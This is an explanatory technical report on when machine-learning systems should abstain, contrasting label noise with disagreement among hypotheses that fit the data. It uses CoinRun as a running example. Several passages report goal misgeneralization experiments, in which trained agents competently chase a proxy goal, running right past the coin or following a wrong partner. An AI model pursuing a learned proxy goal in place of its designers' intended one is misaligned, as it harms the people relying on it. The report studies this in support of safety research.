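# Abstaining because of label noise versus abstaining because of hypothesis disagreement

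## Two reasons for a learner to say "I don't know"

In machine learning, abstention (also called rejection) means that a trained system declines to predict or act on an input, usually for a fixed penalty. A person or a slower procedure then handles the case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and names medical diagnosis and engineering as areas where a wrong answer can do serious harm. The idea dates back at least to 1957, when Chow published his first paper on it.

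A system can abstain for two different reasons. The outcome may be uncertain even to someone who knows the true rule, as with the toss of a fair coin. Or several rules may fit all the data the system has seen and still give different answers for the current input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the difference may be irrelevant for a system that must always answer, since it will pick the more likely answer either way. The difference matters once the system may refuse to answer or gather more information first.

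### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, receives a list of inputs, each with its correct answer, called a label. Its task is to answer well on inputs outside the list. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that gives an answer, or a probability for each answer, on every input. The designer fixes a class of hypotheses in advance, such as all straight lines or all the functions that a certain neural network can compute, and training picks one that does well on the examples.

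Usually more than one hypothesis in the class does well. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that fit the training data. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) takes this definition from Mitchell's 1977 work. The version space can only shrink as labels are added, and its size also depends on the class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with rectangles drawn around a cluster of positive examples. If the class contains only upright rectangles, all those that fit the data agree about certain new points. If it also contains tilted rectangles, the ones that fit the same data no longer all agree about those points. Whether the data settle a question therefore depends on which hypotheses the class contains.

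Evaluating a learner that may abstain requires two scores, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs that the learner answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, where the loss is the penalty for a mistake. If a learner receives 1,000 inputs, answers 900 and gets 9 of those wrong, with a loss of 1 for each error, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. Neither score directly measures the harm done by the 100 refusals. Neither score means much alone, either. As El-Yaniv and Wiener observe, any learner can reduce its errors to zero by rejecting every input, but it is then useless.

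### A game with two possible goals

CoinRun is a simple video game in which software generates each new level. A character called the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. Researchers use the game for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labels. The scheme above still applies with small changes: in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat what the agent observes as the input and the action it takes as the answer.

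This report uses a simplified version as its running example. Each input is a picture of a level that includes the agent, and the label is the correct next move. The designer wants the agent to get the coin, but in every training level the coin is at the right-hand end. The hypotheses "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore fit the data equally well. A real version space would contain many more hypotheses, but two are enough to show the problem.

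Consider three inputs on which the trained agent has to move.

- **The familiar level.** The coin lies at the right-hand end, as always, and the way is clear. Both hypotheses recommend a move to the right.
- **The fork.** The path splits into an upper and a lower branch. One of them leads on to the right-hand end, where the coin lies, and the other is a dead end. The picture does not show which is which, and across many levels each branch turns out to be the correct one half the time. Forks are common in training.
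- **The displaced coin.** The coin lies in the middle of the level, and the agent stands just to the right of it, with the rest of the level still ahead. "Get the coin" recommends a move to the left. "Go to the right-hand end" recommends a move to the right. Nothing like this occurs in training.

A strict version space assumes labels without noise, because it drops a hypothesis at its first mistake. The outcome at a fork is random, so the definition of fitting the data needs a small adjustment. A hypothesis now has to give probabilities, and it fits if they match the frequencies in the data. Both goals assign probability one half to each branch at a fork, which matches the training record, so both fit.

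| Input | "Get the coin" | "Go to the right-hand end" | Uncertainty left for someone who knows the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar level | right | right | none |
| Fork | either branch, even odds | either branch, even odds | all of it |
| Displaced coin | left | right | none |

### What knowing the goal would change

Telling the learner which of the two goals is the true one doesn't help at the fork, because the agent is trying to go right under either goal and still doesn't know which branch is the dead end. It does resolve the uncertainty at the displaced coin, where each goal by itself determines the move.

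Label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of outcomes that would remain for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would help only with the question about the word.

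A learner can abstain when the outcome itself is uncertain, as in Chow's rule, or where hypotheses that fit the data disagree.

Label noise need not be truly random. One branch of the fork is a dead end, and a wider picture would show which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap when the learner sees one measurement and separate cleanly when it also sees a second. Whether an uncertainty counts as noise therefore depends on what the learner can see and on the class of hypotheses. Both are fixed in the running example, where the fork counts as noise because more levels of the same sort, seen through the same pictures, will only confirm that the odds are even.

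The definition of epistemic uncertainty needs more defence, because much of the literature defines it differently, as the uncertainty that more information would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also adopt this definition, and many researchers take "more information" to mean more training data. The displaced coin shows the problem with that reading. A million more training levels with the coin at the right-hand end would be consistent with both goals, so the uncertainty would not count as epistemic, and if there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it would have to be noise. Yet a single labelled level with the coin in the middle would remove it completely.

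*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) builds a proof from a case with this structure. All training inputs come from one location, where the labels are fair coin tosses, while a hidden bit fixes the label at another location. No amount of data from the training location gives any information about the bit, but one label from the other location reveals it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty itself and where new data may come from. He therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove. The displaced coin belongs to the second part. Defining epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true hypothesis covers both parts and avoids the contradiction.

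Usage in the field is still fairly chaotic. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that researchers use each of the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities, and often treat those quantities as interchangeable. One of the conflicts bears directly on the running example. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction with language-model agents in mind, considers a learner that has narrowed the possible models down to two, each certain of its answer. The learner has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty left if the term means disagreement among the possible models, but almost none if it means the size of the set of possible models. For an agent that has to move, disagreement seems the more useful reading, since two remaining goals are enough to send it in opposite directions.

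Hendrickx and colleagues classify the reasons for rejection somewhat differently. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the true relationship between inputs and answers, either because outcomes are random or because the true rule lies outside the chosen class. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training examples. The fork is a clear case of ambiguity, and the displaced coin would count as novel. But a familiar level with a new background colour would also count as novel, even though both goals still lead to a move to the right there. The displaced coin is hard because the hypotheses disagree about it, and an input can be novel without causing such disagreement.

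### When the learner settles on the wrong goal

When the coin has been moved, an ordinary agent acts rather than abstaining, because training has left it with only one way of behaving. If that behaviour amounts to "go to the right-hand end", the result is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The new situations come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

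The word "competent" matters in this definition. Shah and colleagues contrast two failures of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered past every obstacle and followed that partner, collecting so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing. They stress that the feedback in training was correct, which separates goal misgeneralization from cases in which the designer wrote down the wrong reward.

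Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, the main one in the game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the levels well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained another agent on CoinRun and saw it jump over a coin in the middle of a level and keep heading right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the CoinRun experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

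Two details make the result slightly less tidy than the simplified game. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit it somewhat more often, so the coin perhaps attracted them slightly. "Go to the right-hand end" also covers more than one hypothesis, because the agents might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right".

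The remedy that worked in CoinRun was to include training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy goal (the stand-in that the agent may have learned). When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every optimal way to pursue the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if at least one is not. The familiar level and the fork are non-distinguishing, and the displaced coin is distinguishing. Training on non-distinguishing levels alone never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally.

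That small share won't always be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels are sufficiently rare in training, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere still scores close to the best possible, so imperfect training may well stop there. A goal can therefore survive training even though a few examples count against it. A more general lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The lemma includes "may" because the data don't rule out the wrong goal but don't favor it either, so which goal the agent learns depends on something else.

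Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the tie-breaking fairly clearly. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the rewards did not favour either. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. That preference must have come from the built-in leanings, or inductive bias, of the network and the training algorithm. A designer who had wanted the agent to seek lines would have discovered the preference only at the test.

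## Chow's rule for abstaining when the outcome itself is uncertain

At the fork in the running example, even a learner that knows the true goal has to guess. The rule for such inputs, the oldest in the field, comes from Chow (1957). *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* deals with machines that read printed text, where worn print and noise in the device can make a character look like either of two letters. Chow gave a weight to each possible result (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and derived the system with the lowest expected total. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, placed the loss for a rejection between the loss for a correct answer and the loss for an error. A system should always reject if the loss for a rejection is below that range, and never reject if it is above it.

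### Deriving the rule

In the simplest version, a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a fixed loss d. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) traces this version to a second paper by Chow, from 1970. The true probability of each possible answer, or class, at a given input is the share of all cases with that input in which the answer is correct. The rule follows in four steps.

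1. An answer that is correct with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q.
2. The best answer is therefore the most probable class. If its true probability is p, the expected loss of answering is 1 − p.
3. Abstaining costs d whatever the outcome.
4. The learner should answer if 1 − p is at most d, and abstain otherwise. When the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

The total expected loss is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input doesn't affect the loss at any other. Making the choice with the lower expected loss at every input therefore minimizes the total. In terms of probability, the rule is to answer when p is at least 1 − d.

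With two classes, the more probable one has a probability of at least 1/2, so the expected loss of choosing it is at most 1/2. If d, the loss for abstaining, is above 1/2, answering always has a lower expected loss than abstaining, and the rule never leads to abstaining. With N classes, the highest probability can be as low as 1/N, so the value of d above which the rule never leads to abstaining rises to 1 − 1/N, which is 0.8 for five classes.

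At the fork each branch is right half the time, so the rule abstains for any d below 1/2. At the displaced coin it never abstains, because the true goal leaves only one correct move. Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so it responds only to label noise.

The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. Franc and colleagues state it for any loss function. The learner finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is above d. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a patient has the disease with probability 0.15. The expected loss is 1.5 for answering "healthy" and 0.85 for answering "ill". "Ill" is therefore the better answer even though the patient is probably healthy, and the learner should abstain if d is below 0.85. With unequal losses, the top probability alone doesn't determine which answer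 is best or whether to abstain, so the rest of this section assumes that all errors have the same loss.

### A worked example

Let d be 0.2, so that five abstentions count as much as one error. The learner receives 100 inputs. The top class has a true probability of 0.95 on 60 of them and 0.60 on the other 40.

If the learner answers everything, it can expect 3 errors on the 60 clear inputs and 16 on the 40 doubtful ones, for a total loss of 19. Under Chow's rule, it answers the clear inputs, because their error probability of 0.05 is below the loss of 0.2 for abstaining, and abstains on the doubtful ones, because their error probability of 0.40 is above it. The expected loss is then 11, with 3 from errors and 8 from the 40 abstentions.

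Abstaining reduces the total loss, but on average 24 of the 40 answers that the learner withholds would have been correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that rejecting more cases can mean rejecting some that would have been classified correctly, and that handling many rejected cases usually takes too much time in real applications. The value of d determines how many abstentions are worth accepting to avoid an error.

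| Policy | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Cost if d = 0.03 | Cost if d = 0.2 | Cost if d = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 100% | 19 | 19% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Answer the 60 clear inputs | 60% | 3 | 5% | 4.2 | 11 | 21 |
| Answer none | 0% | 0 | undefined | 3 | 20 | 45 |

Abstaining on everything is best when d is below 0.05, answering only the clear inputs is best between 0.05 and 0.40, and answering everything is best above 0.40. As d falls, the learner abstains first on the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, so expected errors fall and abstentions rise.

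### Setting a target instead of a cost

Often nobody can name a sensible d. Franc and colleagues give the case in which errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. For example, a hospital might count missed diagnoses in patients and referrals in doctors' hours. The designer can instead use the bounded-improvement model, which fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and maximises coverage, or the bounded-abstention model, which fixes the lowest acceptable coverage and minimises selective risk. Chow had already considered something close to the bounded-abstention model in 1957, when he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate.

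The literature tends to treat these formulations as separate problems. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses the name "learning to reject" for methods that start from costs and "selective prediction" for methods that start from a target. Yet Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations share one form of optimal strategy. For each input, the learner finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below a threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. The strategies differ only in the threshold and in how they handle inputs whose loss equals it.

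An exchange argument shows why Chow's rule is optimal for either target. Suppose a learner answers one input with an expected loss of 0.40 and refuses an equally common input with an expected loss of 0.05. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk, so the original policy can't have been optimal for either target. Once no such swap remains, the learner answers only inputs with expected loss up to some cut-off, as Chow's rule does.

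The handling of ties matters more here than it did with a fixed cost. Suppose the designer of the system with 100 inputs wants a selective risk of at most 10%. Answering the 60 clear inputs gives 5%, so the system can also answer some doubtful ones. Adding 10 of those gives 7 expected errors in 70 answers, which is exactly 10%. All 40 doubtful inputs carry the same risk, so the optimal strategy answers each with probability 1/4. For a target coverage of 80%, it answers each with probability 1/2, and the selective risk is 13.75%.

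A limit on average risk does not limit the risk of each answer. The learner meets the 10% target even though on some inputs its answers are wrong 40% of the time, because the clear inputs pull the average down. A designer who wants every answer to have at most a 10% risk of error needs the cost-based rule with d set to 0.1.

### From true probabilities to a model's confidence

These proofs all assume that the learner knows the true probabilities. Chow stated this assumption in 1957, taking the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given. The assumption may have been reasonable for a machine that reads a single typeface. It is much less reasonable for photographs or game levels, where an exact input may occur only once, so nobody can count how often each answer is correct for it.

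The usual solution is the plug-in rule, which puts a trained model's estimated probabilities in place of the true ones. A neural network classifier typically produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The system treats the largest number as its confidence and abstains when that confidence is below a set value. This confidence threshold is probably the most familiar form of abstention in machine learning. It has the same form as Chow's rule, except that p is now the model's estimate instead of the true probability. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* (2019) notes that the quality of the plug-in rule depends heavily on those estimates.

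A common alternative to setting the threshold at 1 − d is to run the model on labelled examples it did not see in training and choose the threshold that meets the target on them. This corrects for confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, but not for cases where the model is more confident on a risky input than on a safe one.

Suppose the model's confidence is wrong for only 40 of the 100 inputs. It is 0.97 for 20 doubtful inputs whose true top probability is 0.60, and 0.70 for 20 clear inputs whose true top probability is 0.95. With d at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the learner answers the 20 overrated inputs and the 40 clear inputs with correct estimates, and abstains on the other 40. The 10 expected errors and 40 abstentions give an expected loss of 18, compared with 11 if every estimate were correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 adds the 20 underrated inputs and reduces the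 loss to 15. No threshold does better, because any threshold low enough to include the clear inputs also includes the overrated ones.

Fumera and colleagues make the same argument with two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. They assume that a model estimates the class probabilities well where the classes lie far apart and badly where they overlap, which is where abstention matters. In the overlap, the model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other, and no single threshold rejects the same region that Chow's rule would reject using the true probabilities. A higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the underestimated class can reject that region. They conclude that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain significant errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class.

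Their general theorem is that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives accuracy equal to or higher than that of a single threshold. This is weaker than it may sound, because the designer can always get equal accuracy by setting all the class thresholds to the same value. Whether separate thresholds help depends on how the errors are spread over the predicted classes. If the 20 overrated inputs are the only ones that the model labels "carrots", a threshold of 0.98 for carrots and 0.65 for everything else brings the cost back to 11. If those inputs are spread evenly over all the classes, separate thresholds can't isolate them.

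Fumera and colleagues compared separate rejection thresholds for each class with a single threshold, using remote-sensing data from farmland near Feltwell in England. Each of the 10,944 pixels had 15 measurements from optical and radar channels and belonged to one of five classes, such as sugar beets, carrots or bare soil. They trained a small neural network and a classifier that labels each pixel by its 21 nearest neighbours in the training data. Both were more accurate with class thresholds than with a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of one test set more closely than one can, so the true advantage may well be smaller than measured.

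### Measuring the gap between real and ideal abstention

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask how much of the shortfall comes from wrong estimates and how much from other causes. They compare each classifier with an imaginary oracle that gives the same answers but accepts all the correct ones before any wrong one. If a classifier is right 81% of the time when it answers everything, the oracle has perfect accuracy at any coverage up to 81%. At higher coverage it must accept some errors, so its accuracy is 81% divided by the coverage. The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage.

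This is a harder standard than Chow's rule. In the example with 100 inputs, the true probabilities give 95% accuracy at 60% coverage, while the oracle has 100%. No feature of the 60 clear inputs shows which 3 answers will be wrong, so no real learner could close that part of the gap.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that five terms together limit the size of the gap:

- the error that label noise alone causes on the answered inputs
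- approximation error, which arises when the model's class of hypotheses is too limited to contain the best possible rule
- ranking error, the accuracy lost because the confidence scores put inputs in the wrong order
- statistical noise from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

With the misjudged confidences from the example, a learner at 60% coverage gets 50 of its 60 answers right, or 83.3%, which leaves a gap of 16.7 percentage points. A perfect ranking would still leave 5 points because of label noise, and the other 11.7 are ranking error.

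The terms don't always add up to the gap, because their sum is only an upper bound. If the learner answers all 100 inputs, the label-noise term is 19 points but the gap is zero, since the oracle has to accept the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the terms interact. A larger model often both reduces approximation error and improves the ranking, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to one cause.

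Their experiments varied one source at a time as far as possible. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, more overlap between the crescents lowered accuracy across coverage levels, and a more flexible model came closer to the oracle. Larger networks also had smaller gaps to the oracle on two collections of photographs. The clearest figures come from multiple-choice tests of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They give the gap averaged over all coverage levels, where zero is ideal. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap was 0.107 (10.7 percentage points) for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it fell from 0.114 to 0.091.

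Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how noisy they were. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute the difference to label noise, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. They sorted the questions by agreement between humans and language models, which can disagree simply because a question is hard. If a question has one correct answer that a small model doesn't know, the outcome itself isn't uncertain. The results do show that abstention by confidence works much worse on hard or disputed questions.

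Rabanser and Papernot also show that recalibrating a trained model, which designers often do in the hope of better abstention, may do little to reduce the gap. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence indicates, for example 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. If recalibration keeps the confidence scores in the same order, the learner answers the same inputs at any given coverage, so the gap doesn't change. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. With three or more classes this can change the order of two inputs, but they show that this happens only for rare combinations of scores. In their tests on photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble of five separately trained networks, which averages their predictions, reduced the gap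 the most because it reordered the inputs.

Calibration still matters when the designer starts from a loss d for each abstention. Suppose a model reports 0.99 instead of 0.95 on the clear inputs and 0.85 instead of 0.60 on the doubtful ones. It ranks the inputs correctly, so it would do as well as possible at a target coverage of 60%. But with d at 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, it answers everything, for a total loss of 19. Recalibration would reduce the loss to 11.

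To check for remaining ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second, small network to predict the first network's errors from the first network's internal features. If the second network predicts these errors better than the first network's confidence score does, the features contain information that the score lacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this advantage grew considerably during training for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for ensembles.

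Every term except label noise depends on choices that a designer can at least partly control, though distribution shift is harder to plan for. The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test photographs more severely, and it was also wide on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A displaced coin would also fall under the distribution shift term, because the decomposition has no separate term for disagreement among hypotheses that fit the training data.

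## Abstaining where hypotheses that fit the data disagree

Chow's rule never abstains at the displaced coin, where the agent doesn't know which goal is the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener propose the consistent selective strategy for this kind of ignorance. The learner answers an input only if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, and it abstains on all other inputs, which make up the region of disagreement. In the running example, the agent would move right on the familiar level and abstain at the displaced coin.

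### Why unanimous answers are never wrong

The strategy is guaranteed to make no errors if the class contains the true hypothesis and every training label is correct.

1. The true hypothesis gives the right answer on every training example, so it is always in the version space.
2. When the learner answers, all hypotheses in the version space agree, including the true one.
3. The learner's answer is therefore the true answer.

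The selective risk is exactly zero, with certainty, and the proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

Even when all the hypotheses that fit the data agree, they can be wrong if a label is incorrect or the class doesn't contain the true hypothesis. Suppose a machine is faulty whenever its temperature reaches some unknown whole number of degrees between 1 and 100, which gives 100 hypotheses. An engineer has recorded a normal machine at 40 degrees and a faulty one at 60. The thresholds from 41 to 60 fit both records, so the learner answers "normal" up to 40 degrees and "faulty" from 60 degrees, and abstains in between. Now suppose the true threshold is 50 and the engineer also wrongly records a machine at 55 degrees as normal. Only the thresholds from 56 to 60 still fit, so the learner wrongly answers "normal" at 52 degrees. Even with correct labels, if the machine is also faulty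 below 10 degrees, no single threshold describes it, and the learner wrongly answers "normal" at 5 degrees because every threshold that fits the records gives that answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers an input on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree. At least one of them contradicts the answer, and that one may be the true hypothesis. If it is, the training data could still have been the same, so the strategy would have given the same answer and been wrong. A strategy that never errs must therefore abstain wherever the consistent selective strategy does. In the displaced-coin example, moving in either direction is wrong under one of the two goals.

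The strategy is therefore optimal only for a designer who requires zero errors whichever hypothesis is true. A designer who has good reason to think some of the hypotheses are improbable, or who can tolerate a few errors, may prefer a learner that answers more often.

### A test for linear classifiers

The learner can't list the version space when the class is infinite, but it doesn't need to. A linear classifier separates two classes of points with a straight line, or with a flat surface when there are more than two measurements. For such classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give an exact test for each new input:

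1. Add the new input to the training data with a positive label, and check whether a line can still separate the two classes.
2. Replace the positive label with a negative one and check again.
3. Abstain if both enlarged data sets are separable. Otherwise give the label that keeps the data separable.

The test is exact because a line that fits an enlarged data set also fits the original data, and so belongs to the version space. If both labels are possible, two lines in the version space disagree about the input. The learner can check separability quickly and does so only when an input arrives, so it never has to map the whole region of disagreement. Neural networks have no comparably fast exact test, so designers have to rely on approximations.

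Four training points show how abstaining on disagreement differs from using a confidence threshold. The negative examples are at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the positive ones are at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The separating line farthest from all four is the vertical line x = 2. An input's distance from this decision boundary is a common measure of confidence.

| New input | Distance from the boundary | Separable if positive? | Separable if negative? | Decision |
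|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1) | 0.5 | yes | yes | abstain |
| (5, 1) | 3 | yes | no | answer "positive" |
| (8, 10) | 6 | yes | yes | abstain |

The point (5, 1) lies just behind the two positive examples, and no line that fits the training data can group it with the negative ones. The point (8, 10) is twice as far from the boundary, but a sloping line that passes above both positive examples and below (8, 10) also fits the training data and labels the point negative. Any distance threshold that accepts (5, 1) also accepts (8, 10), so no threshold can predict on the first and abstain on the second.

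El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the optimal rule is not a threshold on soft scores, the graded outputs commonly used as confidence. They also suggest combining the two approaches. The learner answers whenever all hypotheses in the version space agree, regardless of its confidence, and otherwise uses the existing rejection method. Under the two assumptions the extra answers are always correct, so the combination can't do worse than the existing method. In their trials it did better than rejection based on distance from the decision boundary.

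### How much the learner can answer

A guarantee of zero errors would be worth little if the learner abstained on almost everything. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a lower limit on coverage. Let |F| be the number of hypotheses, m the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability that the limit fails because the training sample was unlucky. With probability at least 1 − δ,

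coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms in the bracket are 69.3 and 3.0. Their sum divided by 1,000 is 0.072, so coverage is at least about 93%. With 10,000 examples this lower bound rises to 99.3%, and with 72 or fewer it gives no guarantee.

The proof starts with any set of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The whole set can remain in the version space after training only if none of the m examples fell in that region of disagreement, since any example there would have eliminated at least one member. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). A class of |F| hypotheses has 2^|F| subsets, so the probability that any such set survives is at most 2^|F| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The argument assumes that training examples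 and later inputs come from the same distribution.

An ordinary learner, which answers every input with a hypothesis from the version space, has a limit on errors that is much lower than this limit on abstentions. By a standard result that El-Yaniv and Wiener cite, its error rate is at most (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / m, or 0.76% in the same example. This limit depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so doubling the class to 200 hypotheses adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the limit on errors but about 7 points to the limit on abstentions.

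Requiring unanimity can make a learner abstain often, because a single dissenting hypothesis blocks an answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes the learner abstains on nearly every input it hasn't seen. In their example, each hypothesis labels a different input positive and all the others negative. Each negative training example therefore eliminates only one hypothesis, and the learner must keep abstaining this often until the positive input turns up. Classes with more structure allow higher coverage. In the temperature example, the thresholds that fit the data always form an unbroken run, and the 100 thresholds contain only 5,050 possible runs. Replacing 2^100 with 5,050 in the proof raises the guaranteed coverage with 1,000 examples from 93% to almost 99%.

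A designer who wants more coverage can let the learner answer a random share of the inputs in the region of disagreement, using any hypothesis that fits the data. The share ranges from 0, which gives the consistent selective strategy, to 1, which gives an ordinary learner. The expected number of errors grows in proportion to the share.

### When every input is in dispute

Infinite classes have no such general guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with an example in which all inputs are spread evenly along two arcs that bulge towards each other across a gap. The true rule is a line through the gap.

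The training points on the right-hand arc are the corners of a polygon, and because the arc curves, any new point on it lies outside that polygon. A line down the middle of the gap puts the new point on the same side as the rest of its arc, but a line between the new point and the polygon puts the new point on the same side as the left-hand arc. Both lines fit all the training data, so the learner has to abstain. The same is true of every point it hasn't seen, so coverage stays at zero no matter how many examples the designer collects.

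With 1,000 examples, a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote implies that, with 95% probability, every line that fits the data misclassifies at most about 5% of new inputs. But the lines misclassify different inputs, and for each new input at least one line gives a different label from the others.

The arcs are an extreme case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds (Gaussian distributions), coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the data grow. Coverage depends on how many training examples it takes to determine the version space. In the temperature example, two are enough, the hottest normal machine and the coolest faulty one, and the rest are redundant. With Gaussian clouds, only a few points at the edge of each cloud matter, so a new point will probably be redundant. On the arcs, every training point is at the edge,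 so none is redundant.

The guarantee for Gaussian clouds is nevertheless weak for samples of ordinary size. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound on the share of abstentions is (ln m)^(d²) / m, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of measurements. With two measurements, the bound is above 1 for 1,000 examples, and therefore uninformative, and about 0.04 for a million. Each further measurement makes the bound much weaker. Actual coverage may well be higher than the theorem guarantees.

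### Learning from each "I don't know"

The consistent selective strategy learns from a fixed set of examples and then stops, but an agent in a game or a building keeps encountering new inputs, and its actions affect which ones. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed a form of learning for this setting, called KWIK after the paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*.

The motivating example is an agent that travels repeatedly across a small network with three routes. Each link has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. The agent tries the middle route, which costs 13. A natural guess at the weights fits everything it has seen and predicts a cost of 14 for the top route, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top route costs 12. An agent that checked which costs its data determine would find that the cost of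 one type of link on the top route is still unknown. It would try that route, observe the missing cost and then know all the weights.

A KWIK learner works under the following rules.

1. The learner knows the class of hypotheses. The environment picks the true one from the class and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment presents an input, which it may choose to make the task as hard as possible.
3. The learner answers or says "I don't know".
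4. Every answer must be correct, or within a set distance ε of the truth if it is a number. A single bad answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
5. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the label, which may be noisy.
6. The total number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit, whatever the inputs.

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues describe a simple method they call enumeration. The learner keeps the version space and computes the answer of each hypothesis in it. If they all agree, the learner outputs that answer. If not, it outputs "I don't know", observes the label and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. Since the hypotheses disagreed, this removes at least one. The true hypothesis always remains, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can output "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

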